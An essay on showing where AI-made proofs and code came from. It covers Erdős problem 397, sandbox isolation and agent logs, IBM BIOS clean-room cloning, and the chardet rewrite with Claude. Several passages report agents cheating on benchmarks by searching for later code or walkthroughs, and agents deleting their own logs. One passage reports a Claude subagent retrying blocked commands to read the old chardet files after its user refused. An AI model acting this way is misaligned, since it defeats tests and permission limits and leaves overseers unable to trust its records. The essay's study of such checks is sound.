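# Clean-room isolation and trajectory logging as provenance guarantees for AI-produced work

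## What it means to certify where a piece of work came from

A provenance guarantee is evidence of where a piece of work came from, based on how it was made rather than how it looks. Museums have long asked for a painting's history because a good forgery looks genuine. AI systems now produce programs and mathematical proofs, which need the same kind of evidence.

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities ran a mathematics system called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia produced a simple, correct counterexample for problem 397, but the problem later turned out to be a variant of one from the 2012 test that selects China's olympiad team (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The counterexample is correct whether Aletheia found it independently or had already encountered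 the olympiad solution, so checking the mathematics cannot show which happened.

Aletheia runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Most of this training happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Later rounds add other data, sometimes including users' own sessions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, acting, seeing the result and acting again. Each act is a tool call, in which the model writes a request, such as to run a file or fetch a page, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input.

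### Correct, understood, originated

People easily confuse three questions about a piece of work: whether it is correct, whether the submitter understands it, and whether the submitter originated it, meaning that they produced the solution without taking it from an existing one.

Whether work is correct, whether the person presenting it understands it, and whether it originated with them are separate questions. A pupil who recites Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes gives a correct proof but may not understand any of it. A lecturer who explains to a class where Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem fails understands an argument that is incorrect and someone else's. Original work can also be wrong. Of the 200 Aletheia answers that Feng and colleagues could mark definitely right or wrong, 137 had fundamental flaws, and Aletheia probably copied few of those from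 anywhere.

Evolutionary programs can originate work without understanding it. The philosopher Margaret Boden describes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004) how they make random changes to their own rules, keep the best results and repeat the process, and how biochemists use them to help design new molecules. The programs could not explain the molecules they help design.

Being first in the world is a separate matter. Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, even though one of them did so first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's view that originality depends on the causal process that produced the work, so independent work is original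 even when someone else got there earlier. American copyright law likewise treats two identical poems as original if the poets who wrote them knew nothing of each other.

So independent rediscovery is origination without priority. (The vocabulary does drift. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, borrow Boden's terms to score AI research agents, but their P-creativity means new relative to the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run. An idea that the model absorbed in training and first tries on the sixth attempt could score well.)

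Solutions that look new often have a predecessor. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies a community wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, with data to the end of June 2026. The wiki listed 57 problems that AI had solved with little human involvement and for which nobody had identified comparable earlier work. For another 24, somebody identified comparable work only after the AI's solution. Those 24 are roughly three in ten of the 81 combined, and the 57 may shrink if people find more earlier work. The tally cannot show how many of the 24 solutions AI found independently and how many it recalled from existing work.

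### Why tests of the finished work cannot settle origin

Proof that a solution was the first would also prove that it was not copied, but a failed literature search is only weak evidence of being first. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes mathematicians posting failed literature searches by language models as a "soft certificate" that a problem has no published solution. Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine novel solutions by Aletheia but ended with four, and they removed every one of the others because of questions about the literature, not a mathematical error. Problem 1089 turned out to have been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved it. A search of publications also cannot find a solution in somebody's private notes.

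A similarity test, which compares finished works to see how much they share, misses paraphrase. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. In 24% of the documents, the experts found a method that matched or borrowed heavily from existing papers, and those papers' authors agreed. In one proposal, a published paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph", but the method was the same step for step. Experts in an earlier study had reviewed that proposal for novelty and missed the source.

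Gupta and Pruthi then had a language model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and tested ways to detect the copying. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 they were given. Two language models recognised the copying about 89% of the time when given the right source, but only 51% and 69% when they had to search for it first. Finding the source is therefore harder than recognising the copying. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) reports the same weakness for code. Detectors such as Moss look for matches with known sources, and AI-written code generally has none.

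The models in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment date from 2024, and current ones presumably search better. Better search would find more resemblances, but a resemblance can have more than one cause. After Aletheia's run, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, together produced the same counterexample to problem 397. A similarity test would score the two results as copies, but the problem may have one natural counterexample that was found both times, or the systems may have absorbed the olympiad solution.

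Stricter correctness checks do not show where a proof came from. A computer-verified proof is just as valid if the model remembered it, and Feng and colleagues note that formal verification does not help with this problem. Credit can stay unsettled even when a result is known to be correct. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), in which mathematicians discuss a result by an OpenAI model, raises the concern that the AI-written paper does not properly cite closely related earlier ideas.

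An oral examination doesn't help much either. Textbooks print the motivation next to the proof, so a model can learn both together. Models questioned afterwards also do not reliably report how they got a result, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026).

### What can reach the model

The alternative is to examine how the work was made. What a language model writes next, $y$, depends on its weights $w$, its active context $c$ (the text it is processing at that moment, including instructions and tool results) and a random draw $r$, because the software usually picks at random among likely continuations. This can be written as $y = f(w, c, r)$. The target work is the existing proof or program whose influence one wants to exclude. Since the random draw is unrelated to the target work, the target work could have shaped what the model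 wrote only through $w$ or $c$.

An experiment in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of a model's weights, its context and chance. An agent had to work out how 16 variants of a data-analysis pipeline would perform on measurements of yacht hulls. It started with the results for two variants, could ask for eight more, and had to predict the remaining six. Ning and colleagues then ran the same model 96 more times from the same starting information but without the eight extra results. The best of those runs scored 0.46, below the 0.72 needed for a match. When 30 fresh runs could request their own eight results, nine reached 0.72. The weights were the same throughout, so the added context explains why some of these runs matched when none of the 96 did, and chance played a large part in which nine succeeded.

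All 96 runs without the extra results failed, so the true success rate under that condition is below $1 - 0.01^{1/96}$, or about 4.7%, with 99% confidence. The failures are also modest evidence that the model's weights did not already contain the answer, because otherwise some of those runs should have produced it.

A leak channel is any route by which the target work, or a hint drawn from it, can reach the agent. The main ones are these:

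- Training data. The target work may sit in the text that formed the weights, or a forum thread or later paper may have carried its main idea there.
- Human prompts and hints. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The credit is hers, unless the adult talking with her had been dropping the key ideas into the conversation. A mathematician who nudges an agent towards a promising lemma can do the same without meaning to.
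- Files left in the environment. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which agents repair bugs in real software. Its users caught agents searching the project's stored history for later versions of the code, as NIST, the US standards agency, relates.
- The network. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents looking up walkthroughs of security puzzles online, and also installing a newer release of the very software they were meant to fix.
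- Other agents. An agent in a team takes in what the others write, so one member with web access opens the network to all of them.
- Feedback from tests or a reference program. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, but twenty of them can single out one candidate among a million ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576). An agent that can run the original program freely can reconstruct much of its behaviour without seeing a line of its code.

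People can also leak the target work by selecting among runs. If someone runs an agent a thousand times and keeps the run that matches a known answer, the answer has influenced the result, even though the agent had no access to it during any run. Chance differences between runs can carry information about the target only through this kind of selection, which is a reason to count every run that anyone started.

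Some channels can stay open. Somebody who clones a program, for example, must at some point check that the clone behaves like the original. But anyone making a provenance claim should specify which inputs it allows and when they arrived. Ning and colleagues classify inputs by timing: an example or piece of human advice fixed before the run counts as starting information, a measurement that the agent requested belongs to the run, and advice that a person gives after seeing intermediate results makes the outcome a joint product of human and agent.

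### What isolation proves and what a log proves

Isolation means closing the channels through which the original work could reach whoever is building the new one. In a clean room, the procedure engineers used in the 1980s to clone the IBM PC's built-in software, the builders never see the original and receive only an approved description of it. An AI agent is isolated in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach.

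Isolation supports the claim that the target work did not reach the agent during the run. If the network was off and the work was not among the files, nobody has to read through what the agent did to establish this. The claim assumes that the isolation had no gaps and that somebody checked the files beforehand. It also assumes that the approved description did not give away the solution, because the description is itself a prompt and a careless one can contain the decisive hint.

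A trajectory log records, in order, the prompts, messages, tool calls and tool results of an agent's run. A language model takes in nothing during a run except its context, so saving every context saves everything the model read. Auditors cannot get such a complete record from human engineers. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a recorder that stores the complete context before each call to the model, so that a researcher can look up what the agent saw instead of guessing from its output.

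A log can show that an agent did not do something only if the log is complete, and completeness is hard to show. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out that the usual protections reveal whether anyone has altered an entry, but not whether the software failed to write one. Agents have deleted records of their own actions, and ordinary logging software also loses entries by accident. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds mature tools for recording these systems' runs but none that compels the agent to produce a complete and faithful record. That is a good reason to put the recorder outside the agent's control.

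Even a log of every tool call can miss where part of the work came from. Suppose the agent runs a script that downloads the target program and copies a table from it directly into the finished work. The model's context may contain only a message that the script ended normally. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant with an append-only log, acknowledges that such commands are opaque and that only comparing the working folder before and after can show what they did. Isolation prevents this kind of copying because the script can't download the program with the network off.

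A log can also show that a document was present without showing whether it influenced the output. *ProvenAI* (2026) separates the documents a system nominally used from those its output was sensitive to, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) warns that a chronological record may not reveal whether a piece of evidence supported a particular claim. This matters for origination once the target work has appeared in the context, because it is then very hard to prove that the work made no difference. A complete record showing that it never appeared, directly or through a script, rules out the run itself as a source of influence.

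Clean-room isolation and trajectory logging cover only the run itself. Feng and colleagues checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning on problem 397, and on three other problems whose solutions turned up in the literature, to make sure it had not taken the answers directly from there. They still could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". A sandbox would not have removed this danger, because the model's weights go into the sandbox with the agent. As partial checks, an auditor can test from outside whether a particular collection of text was in the training data, and researchers can measure how much of a known work a model can recite. Ruling out training as a source entirely requires a target work that did not exist, or that no outsider had seen, when the developer gathered the training data.

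## How engineers cloned the IBM PC's BIOS without copying it

IBM launched its Personal Computer in August 1981 and built it mostly from parts and software that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a program on a chip inside the machine that starts the computer and gives other software access to the keyboard, screen and disks. Software for the IBM PC relied on the BIOS, so a rival computer needed a BIOS that behaved the same way to run all of it. IBM held the copyright on the BIOS. OS/2 Museum's *The IBM PC BIOS and Intel ISIS-II* recounts that IBM had also printed the source code, the program as programmers write it, in the PC's Technical Reference manual. Anyone who cloned the BIOS might therefore have to convince a court that they hadn't copied the code from the manual.

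### Two programmers and a specification

Compaq's co-founder Rod Canion says in Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion* that some companies simply used the manual, and lawsuits shut them down. Compaq's lawyers warned that anybody who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the whole project, so Compaq split the work between two programmers. The first read the code, worked out what each part did and wrote a functional specification, which describes what a program must do without giving its code. The second, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from the specification. The job took nine months, and Compaq introduced its portable computer in November 1982.

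A specification can be exact without quoting any code. To read from a disk on an IBM PC, for example, a program puts the number 2 in one of the processor's registers (small storage slots), puts the drive, track and sector in others, and triggers a numbered signal that hands control to the BIOS. The BIOS copies the data into memory and sets a flag if the read fails. A compatible BIOS must do the same, but its author can choose how to write the instructions that start the motor, move the disk head and check for errors.

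Phoenix Technologies used the same method in 1983 and 1984 to write a BIOS that it could license to any manufacturer. Its customers needed to know that IBM would not sue them next. The licence cost $290,000 and came with insurance from The Hartford, according to *Clone Wars*.

Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, part of a legal treatise by Lee Hollaar, describes the general procedure. With the record-keeping that lawyers usually want, it runs like this:

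1. A first team studies the original program. It may read the source code, convert the machine's version back into something readable, test how the program behaves, or use the manuals.
2. The first team writes a complete specification of what the program does.
3. A lawyer reads the specification and takes out anything that reproduces the original's protected wording or design.
4. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes the new program from the specification.
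5. The company keeps the specification and every question and answer that passes between the teams, so that it can show a court what the second team received.

The programmers' questions are a weak point in the isolation. If a programmer asks why a routine runs too slowly, the answer might describe how IBM made its version fast.

The claim that the second team had no exposure depended on whom the company chose and whether a court would believe them. For Compaq, the evidence is Canion's account, which he gave about thirty years later. For Phoenix, History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* reports that the programmers had never read IBM's reference manuals. Vintage-computer enthusiasts also say that Phoenix picked programmers who knew a Texas Instruments processor and had never written code for the Intel chip in the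 IBM PC. This is plausible, since such people would have had little reason to open IBM's manual, but it rests on recollection and hearsay and is less well supported than the claim about the manuals.

*Clone Wars* adds that IBM sued Phoenix and lost. This appears to be a mistake, because History of Information mentions only lawsuits that Phoenix expected. No court seems ever to have examined Phoenix's clean room.

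### What a court infers from similarity

To win a copyright case in the United States, an owner must show that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied the work. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so the owner may instead show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar, according to the U.S. Second Circuit in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Independent creation is a complete defence, even if the two works are identical. Owens explains in *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?* (1993) that companies use clean rooms to make copying harder to prove, because the people who wrote the new program never had access to the old one.

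Courts don't calculate probabilities here, but the reasoning is easier to follow as a formula. Let $C$ mean that the defendant copied, $I$ that they worked independently, and $S$ the similarity that the court observes. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(I \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid I)}.$$

The first fraction on the right gives the odds of copying before anyone compares the works. A convincing clean room makes these odds so low that even a close match proves little. Copying is still possible, because the specification could have contained some of IBM's code, which is why a lawyer reads it. motd.co's *Phoenix Technologies Cloning the IBM PC BIOS* (2013) therefore goes slightly too far in treating copying by Phoenix's programmers as impossible, however similar their BIOS was to IBM's.

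The last fraction depends on how likely a match would be without copying. In *E.F. Johnson v. Uniden* (1985), Uniden had taken apart a competitor's radio software to make a compatible radio, and its own program contained the same errors and unnecessary instructions. Nothing about the radio required these, so independent programmers would almost never have produced them, and the court treated them as strong evidence of copying. Owens advises software companies to hide useless instructions in their programs to catch copiers.

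A match is much weaker evidence of copying when efficiency requires it. If a task has only one good solution, a copier and an independent programmer will both arrive at it, so the last fraction is close to 1. The Second Circuit reasoned this way in *Altai* and held that courts should disregard such similarities.

### Computer Associates v. Altai

The *Altai* case concerned programs that schedule jobs on IBM mainframes. In January 1984 a programmer, Claude Arney, left Computer Associates for Altai and secretly took the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let Computer Associates' scheduler run under different operating systems. He persuaded his friend James Williams at Altai that Altai's scheduler needed a similar component. Arney wrote it within a few months and copied about 30% of it from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew about the copying until Computer Associates sued in 1988.

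Altai then rewrote the component. It locked away Arney's copy of the code, kept him off the project and gave the work to eight programmers who had not worked on the first version. Williams, who never looked at ADAPTER's code, asked Arney which sections he had copied, then gave the programmers a description of the services the new code had to provide. They kept whatever they legitimately could of the old version and finished in about six months.

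Digital Law Online calls this a limited clean room. The courts still assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER, even during the rewrite, and asked only whether the new version was too similar. The copied code was gone, but Computer Associates argued that the program's structure remained much the same.

The Second Circuit recommended a three-step test that lawyers call abstraction, filtration and comparison. The court first describes the original program at several levels, from single instructions through groups of instructions up to the program's overall purpose. At each level, it removes whatever copyright does not protect, including ideas, material already in the public domain, and anything dictated by efficiency or by outside circumstances such as the computer's hardware, the need to work with other programs, or common programming practice. It then compares what is left with the accused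 program and considers how important any copied part is to the original as a whole.

The first version cost Altai $364,444 in damages and profits, but the courts held that the rewrite did not infringe.

The eight programmers' rewrite still used Arney's idea for a separate compatibility component, which had come from ADAPTER. Copyright law allows this because it protects how an author expresses an idea but leaves others free to use the idea. This matters when the procedure is applied to other kinds of work, such as mathematical proofs, where the most valuable part is usually the central idea. If the specification contained that idea, a clean room would show only that the second team had written up the details.

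### NEC v. Intel: a clean room as an experiment

NEC and Intel fought over microcode, the internal program that a processor uses to carry out each instruction. In 1984 NEC launched the V20 and V30, which ran the same software as Intel's 8088 and 8086, but faster. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode. NEC could not deny having had access to it, because NEC had a licence to use Intel's microcode in earlier chips, and its engineer Hiroaki Kaneko had extracted and studied that microcode before he worked on the new ones (Babbage, 2023, *Intel vs NEC*).

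The two programs differed. Intel's had 512 lines of 21 bits each, while NEC's had 1,024 lines of 29 bits, of which 552 carried out the instructions that the chips shared. But Intel had other grounds for suspicion, which Scott Marconda lists in a case note in Brock's *Current Cases* (1989). Intel argued that Kaneko was too inexperienced to have written such a complicated program so quickly and with so few notes. Some errors in Intel's microcode also appeared in NEC's, and NEC's code made surprisingly little use of the new chips' better hardware. NEC answered that the design of the processor left few ways to write the microcode.

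In August 1986 NEC's side had a third version written. Marconda says its purpose was to test that answer, while Babbage describes it as a fallback product that NEC could sell if it lost the case. It may have been both. Gary Davidian, a microcode specialist who had worked at Data General and had never seen Intel's designs, wrote it. Another engineer studied Intel's chips and wrote a specification. Davidian worked at home with specifications for NEC's chips, a program that imitated their hardware, and a set of tests that his microcode had to pass. NEC gave him six months, and he finished in 15 days.

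Davidian's microcode resembled both Intel's and NEC's, and one of his sequences was identical to NEC's. Those two companies' versions were most alike in their short sequences, where a programmer has the least choice. Judge William Gray called the clean-room version "compelling evidence" that the similarities came from technical constraints, and in February 1989 he ruled that NEC had not infringed. He also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

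Davidian's work gave the court a rough estimate of $P(S \mid I)$, the chance that an independent engineer would produce code this similar, which courts usually have to guess. But the estimate came from a single engineer, and NEC was paying him. He also regularly sent questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo, where someone who knew the existing microcode could have included a hint in an answer. The similarity of his version remained in dispute. Tech Monitor reported at the time of the trial that Intel saw significant differences between the clean-room version and Intel's own. Davidian's speed only somewhat weakened Intel's argument about how quickly Kaneko had worked, because Davidian was a specialist and Intel's point was that Kaneko was not.

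The experiment also could not show that Kaneko had worked independently. He had read Intel's microcode and may well have used it. Davidian's result showed only that the similarities were poor evidence of copying. The same experiment would help with Erdős problem 397, where two AI systems produced the same counterexample as Aletheia. If a solver that had definitely never seen the olympiad solution also found that counterexample, the match would be much less suspicious, though we still wouldn't know how Aletheia found it.

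### Useful evidence, but not a legal requirement

After the ruling, Tech Monitor concluded that anyone making a compatible chip would probably have to show that their engineers had no access to the original code. That conclusion was too strict, since NEC won even though its engineer had access to the code.

Two later cases about game consoles made the legal position clearer. In *Sega v. Accolade*, Accolade had disassembled Sega's games to find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Disassembly converts a program's machine code back into readable instructions, and it involves making a copy. The trial judge ruled against Accolade and remarked that it could have "programmed in a 'clean room'" instead, according to Microprocessor Report.

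The remark leaves out the first half of the procedure. Someone still has to study the original, and Sega, unlike IBM, had not printed its code in a manual. Accolade's process was close to a clean room. As Owens explains, the company wrote a manual containing only functional specifications and developed its games from that. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, sided with Accolade. It held that disassembling a program is fair use, a form of copying that the law permits, if someone has a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect.

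The Ninth Circuit went further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold a program that let Macintosh computers run PlayStation games. Its engineers copied Sony's BIOS from a PlayStation, ran it repeatedly while they developed their own software, and disassembled parts of it. The finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court held that the copying during development was fair use, even though the engineers had been exposed to Sony's BIOS throughout, and lifted the order that had stopped sales. *Federal Reverse Engineering Rights* (2004) notes that a software licence can still forbid this kind of study.

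A clean room is therefore good evidence against a charge of copying, but US law does not require one. More important for provenance, winning a copyright case does not show that a company worked something out for itself. Connectix stayed within the law, but it could not have shown that its engineers wrote their BIOS without help from Sony's.

### Copying from memory

People can also copy without meaning to. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a federal judge in New York compared George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" with "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. Both songs repeat a three-note phrase four times and then repeat a second short phrase, with the same grace note at the same point. The judge found the phrases common but the pattern highly unusual. He believed that Harrison had not copied the song deliberately, but held him liable because Harrison had known the earlier song and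 had drawn on it subconsciously. An appeals court upheld the finding in 1983.

Digital Law Online uses the case to warn programmers that they may reproduce code they read long ago. Harrison's honest account of how he wrote the song could not establish where it came from, because he was unaware of the source. A clean room avoids this problem by using people who have never seen the original code and, preferably, have never seen the finished program in use. This is also why Altai was right to exclude Arney entirely, since he would have remembered the source code even if he had started again without it.

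The procedure protected only against knowledge of one particular work. The second team could still have general knowledge of the field, and any company would have wanted it to. NEC's lawyers chose Davidian because he had years of experience with microcode, and he presumably used techniques he had learned from other companies' designs. The *Altai* test likewise lets programmers use standard techniques, wherever they learned them.

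The clean-room method worked because an engineer could know the trade thoroughly without ever having opened IBM's manual, the only one at issue, and could say so under oath. But a language model's training data may include the program it is supposed to replace, and whether such training counts as access is disputed.

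## The chardet rewrite and its published transcripts

Chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. An encoding is a rule for turning bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers store, into letters. Byte 233, for example, is é in a common Western European encoding and й in a common Russian one. Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by translating Mozilla's encoding detector into Python, and users now download it more than 130 million times a month.

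Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over as maintainer the next year. On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, a rewrite he had made in five days with Anthropic's model Claude, and changed the licence from the LGPL to the MIT licence. The LGPL lets anyone use the library, but anyone who distributes a modified version must share its source code under the same licence. The MIT licence lets distributors keep their changes secret and sell the result, as long as they include the copyright notice.

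Blanchard had wanted this for years, because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. The old design had also become slow, and version 7.0.0 ran 41 times as fast as the previous version.

Two days after the release, Pilgrim reappeared and objected. If chardet 7 is a modified version of his library, the LGPL still applies to it. Willison (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Pilgrim wrote that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, so this was not a clean-room implementation, and calling it a complete rewrite made no difference. Blanchard conceded that there had been no strict separation, but said he had started "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree".

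That last part was wrong. Willison noticed within a day that, according to the project's published plan, Claude had consulted a file from the old version. Blanchard later reviewed the raw transcripts of his sessions and published them all, along with a post, *Everything Claude Saw*, that lists each time old chardet code reached the model.

### How Blanchard set up the rewrite

Blanchard began by typing a list of requirements on his phone. The new library had to keep the old name and the same public interface (the functions that other programs call), detect encodings accurately, run fast and contain no LGPL code. With Claude's help, he turned the list into a design document and then a detailed plan. Claude wrote the code from these documents, starting in an empty repository (a project folder that also stores the history of every change). Blanchard told it not to use LGPL code or look at the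 existing chardet.

He also limited what Claude could do without asking. Claude Code, the software that runs Claude as a coding agent, requests the user's permission for many actions, and Blanchard pre-approved only commands for git, which tracks changes to a repository. This was a weak barrier because git can download other people's repositories, and most other actions depended on what Blanchard chose to allow. The computer was online, and at first it held a copy of the old chardet in a neighbouring folder.

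As at Compaq, the specification came from someone who knew the old code, in this case Blanchard, who had maintained it for more than 12 years. He doesn't mention a lawyer checking the specification for traces of the original. The roles also overlapped, since Claude helped write the design document that it then followed, and Blanchard reviewed and tested every piece of the result. The transcripts record what he typed to Claude but can't show how his memory of the old code affected which results he accepted.

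Blanchard calls the process an approximation of a clean room. He argues that using Claude made the new code more independent than if he had written it himself, because after a decade of working with the old version he would have reproduced its patterns. That is plausible for individual lines but less convincing for the overall design, which he specified.

### What the access log contains

The first entry is from 25 February. A subagent, a helper that Claude starts for a particular job, asked to list every file in the old chardet folder. Blanchard refused and interrupted it. The subagent then tried a different command, and the permission system blocked that too. The attempts stopped only after Blanchard moved the empty repository to a part of the disk that shared no parent folder with the old code.

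On the same day, Blanchard deliberately showed Claude three old files. One, `charsets.py`, sorts encodings into eras, such as modern web encodings and old regional ones, and he wanted the new version to sort them the same way. The other two helped prepare text to train the new detector's statistical tables. He told Claude to take inspiration from `create_language_model.py` and to use the data in `languages.py` without copying its code.

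The new library contains some of that material, including the table of which languages use which encodings and a list of substitutes for characters that an old encoding lacks, such as a straight quotation mark for a curly one. The substitutions are identical in both versions. Blanchard says they are facts about the encodings, which is a good answer to a charge of copying. But they aren't independent work, because the log shows that Claude read them in the old file.

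On 26 February Blanchard asked Claude to compare the new version's performance with that of two earlier ones. Claude read a short file, `__init__.py`, from each to find out how to call them. According to Blanchard, it took only the names and types of the functions' inputs.

The largest exposure to the old source came on 27 February. Blanchard had asked for compatibility code so that programs written for chardet 6 would still work with version 7. He had not told Claude to read the old source, but its subagents looked up how some old settings behaved. One fetched the public documentation, and others used a connection to GitHub, which hosts the project, to read `universaldetector.py` in full. The file has about 567 lines and coordinates detection in the old program. From it they took a threshold of 0.20, a table for renaming encodings, the default behaviour of one setting, and the names of public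 functions and attributes.

Blanchard's first point in mitigation is that Claude had written the whole detection engine two days earlier and the repository's history shows it, so the file cannot have influenced that version of the engine. This is strong evidence, and an auditor could extend it by checking what changed in the engine between 25 February and the release on 2 March. The argument depends on dates, so a log needs reliable times as well as contents.

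Second, most of the file was Blanchard's own. Git attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. But git credits a line to whoever last changed it, so a maintainer who tidies somebody else's code is gradually recorded as its author. Blanchard says the file contains patterns from Mozilla's original design. His authorship matters for the licence, since he can license his own work as he likes. It doesn't affect whether Claude originated the new code, because the target work is the old chardet, whoever wrote it.

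The entries list five sessions in which old source files reached Claude, while the summary at the top of Blanchard's post mentions three. Readers can check this because he published both.

According to Blanchard, none of the core detection code entered Claude's active context during the rewrite, including the files that test for each encoding, the tables that rule out impossible byte sequences, and the character-frequency statistics. He mentions one exception, a search of the old language-model files for encoding names. The log has no separate entry for this search.

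Claude also learned from the old library without reading its source. It ran old versions and examined their output, and it read documentation and bug reports, some of which contained file names and error traces. A traditional clean room allows such tests, at least for the team that writes the specification. But chardet is written in Python, so installing an old version normally puts its source code on the disk. Claude could have opened those files, and the transcripts are the evidence that it didn't.

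### What Claude remembered

The access log covers only what Claude saw during the rewrite. Chardet's code had been public for almost 20 years, and Claude had learned about it in training. To find out how much, Blanchard asked Claude to describe the old design in as much detail as it could, without web searches or outside commands. He then checked the answer against version 5.2.0, the latest release when Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

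The old chardet ran dozens of components called probers side by side, each testing for one encoding or a group of them. Many used a state machine, a table that lists which bytes may legally come next after each byte. Claude explained this from memory and worked through an example with two bytes, 196 and 227. In UTF-8, 196 starts a two-byte character but 227 cannot complete it, so the UTF-8 prober stops. In the Chinese encoding GB2312, the two bytes form the character 你, so the GB2312 prober continues.

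Blanchard also identified mistakes Claude made. Claude got the relationships among the probers wrong, left out at least three of them, and gave the wrong formula for the UTF-8 prober's confidence. It gave the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE to states that have only numbers in the real code. Blanchard concludes that Claude understood the architecture thoroughly but could not reliably reproduce the source.

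The mistakes suggest that Claude was not reciting a file. But asking for a description is a weak test of memory. A stronger test would give Claude the first lines of many old files, several times each, and check whether it continued them correctly. A model can also reproduce a passage while coding that it would not mention when asked for an overview.

The check shows that Claude already knew one complete way to solve the problem, so it was not in the same position as Compaq's second programmer, who had never seen the old code.

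### How similar the two versions are

Blanchard's main evidence is a set of similarity tests. JPlag, a tool that universities use to find copied student programs, reduces code to tokens that stand for elements such as function calls and assignments, so renaming variables does not hide copying. It measured an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0.

The two figures use the same matches but divide by different lengths. If the programs have $a$ and $b$ tokens and $m$ of them match, then

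$$\text{average} = \frac{2m}{a+b}, \qquad \text{maximum} = \frac{m}{\min(a,b)}.$$

Here $m$ was 47. The matches were a block of import statements, the setup for command-line options, and a list of language codes that JPlag wrongly paired with an unrelated list of settings.

The average similarity is nearly useless here. Version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines, nearly all of them program-generated tables, and version 7.0.0 has about 4,000, so the average would be tiny even if Claude had copied a lot. In Blanchard's results, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 have an average similarity of only 3.30% but a maximum of 80.05%, although 6.0.0 kept much of the earlier detection code and Blanchard still considers it a derivative. The relevant figure for version 7.0.0 is therefore the maximum of 1.30%, which is still very low.

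His tables compare version 7.0.0 with 6.0.0 and 1.0, but not with 5.2.0, the version Claude was most likely to have memorized. A comparison with 5.2.0 would have been the most direct, but the omission is probably harmless because so much of that version's detection code survived in 6.0.0.

Blanchard also counted the lines that git attributes to Pilgrim. There were 7,188 in version 1.0, 1,207 in version 6.0.0 and none in 7.0.0, even with git's most aggressive search for copied lines. This shows that nobody pasted in Pilgrim's code, but it is weak evidence against paraphrase, since git counts a reworded line as new.

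A third tool, Copydetect, compared individual files. The highest match, 59%, was for a three-line file that most Python command-line programs have in some form. A 10% match between the old `universaldetector.py` and the new `detector.py` is more interesting, because it includes a table that pairs encodings with close relatives, such as ASCII with Windows-1252. Blanchard argues that anyone could have compiled this table from public standards. But according to the log, subagents took a table of renamed encodings, among other things, from `universaldetector.py` on 27 February, and it appears to be the same one. The similarity test alone can't show whether the match is a coincidence. The log makes copying more likely, though the new version needed this table to behave like the old one.

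Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, gives the example of a model translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. A similarity checker would find almost nothing in common between the two programs, yet most people would say that the new one derived from the old.

Blanchard answers by comparing the designs. A translation into Lisp would still have the probers and their state machines, and chardet 7 has neither. It runs 12 stages in order, and each one either settles the answer or narrows the list of candidates. For many encodings, it tries to decode the text with Python and checks whether that fails, whereas the old version checked byte by byte. It then compares the frequencies of byte pairs with stored tables. The difference in design is better evidence than the percentages, because a disguised copy would normally keep the original's structure.

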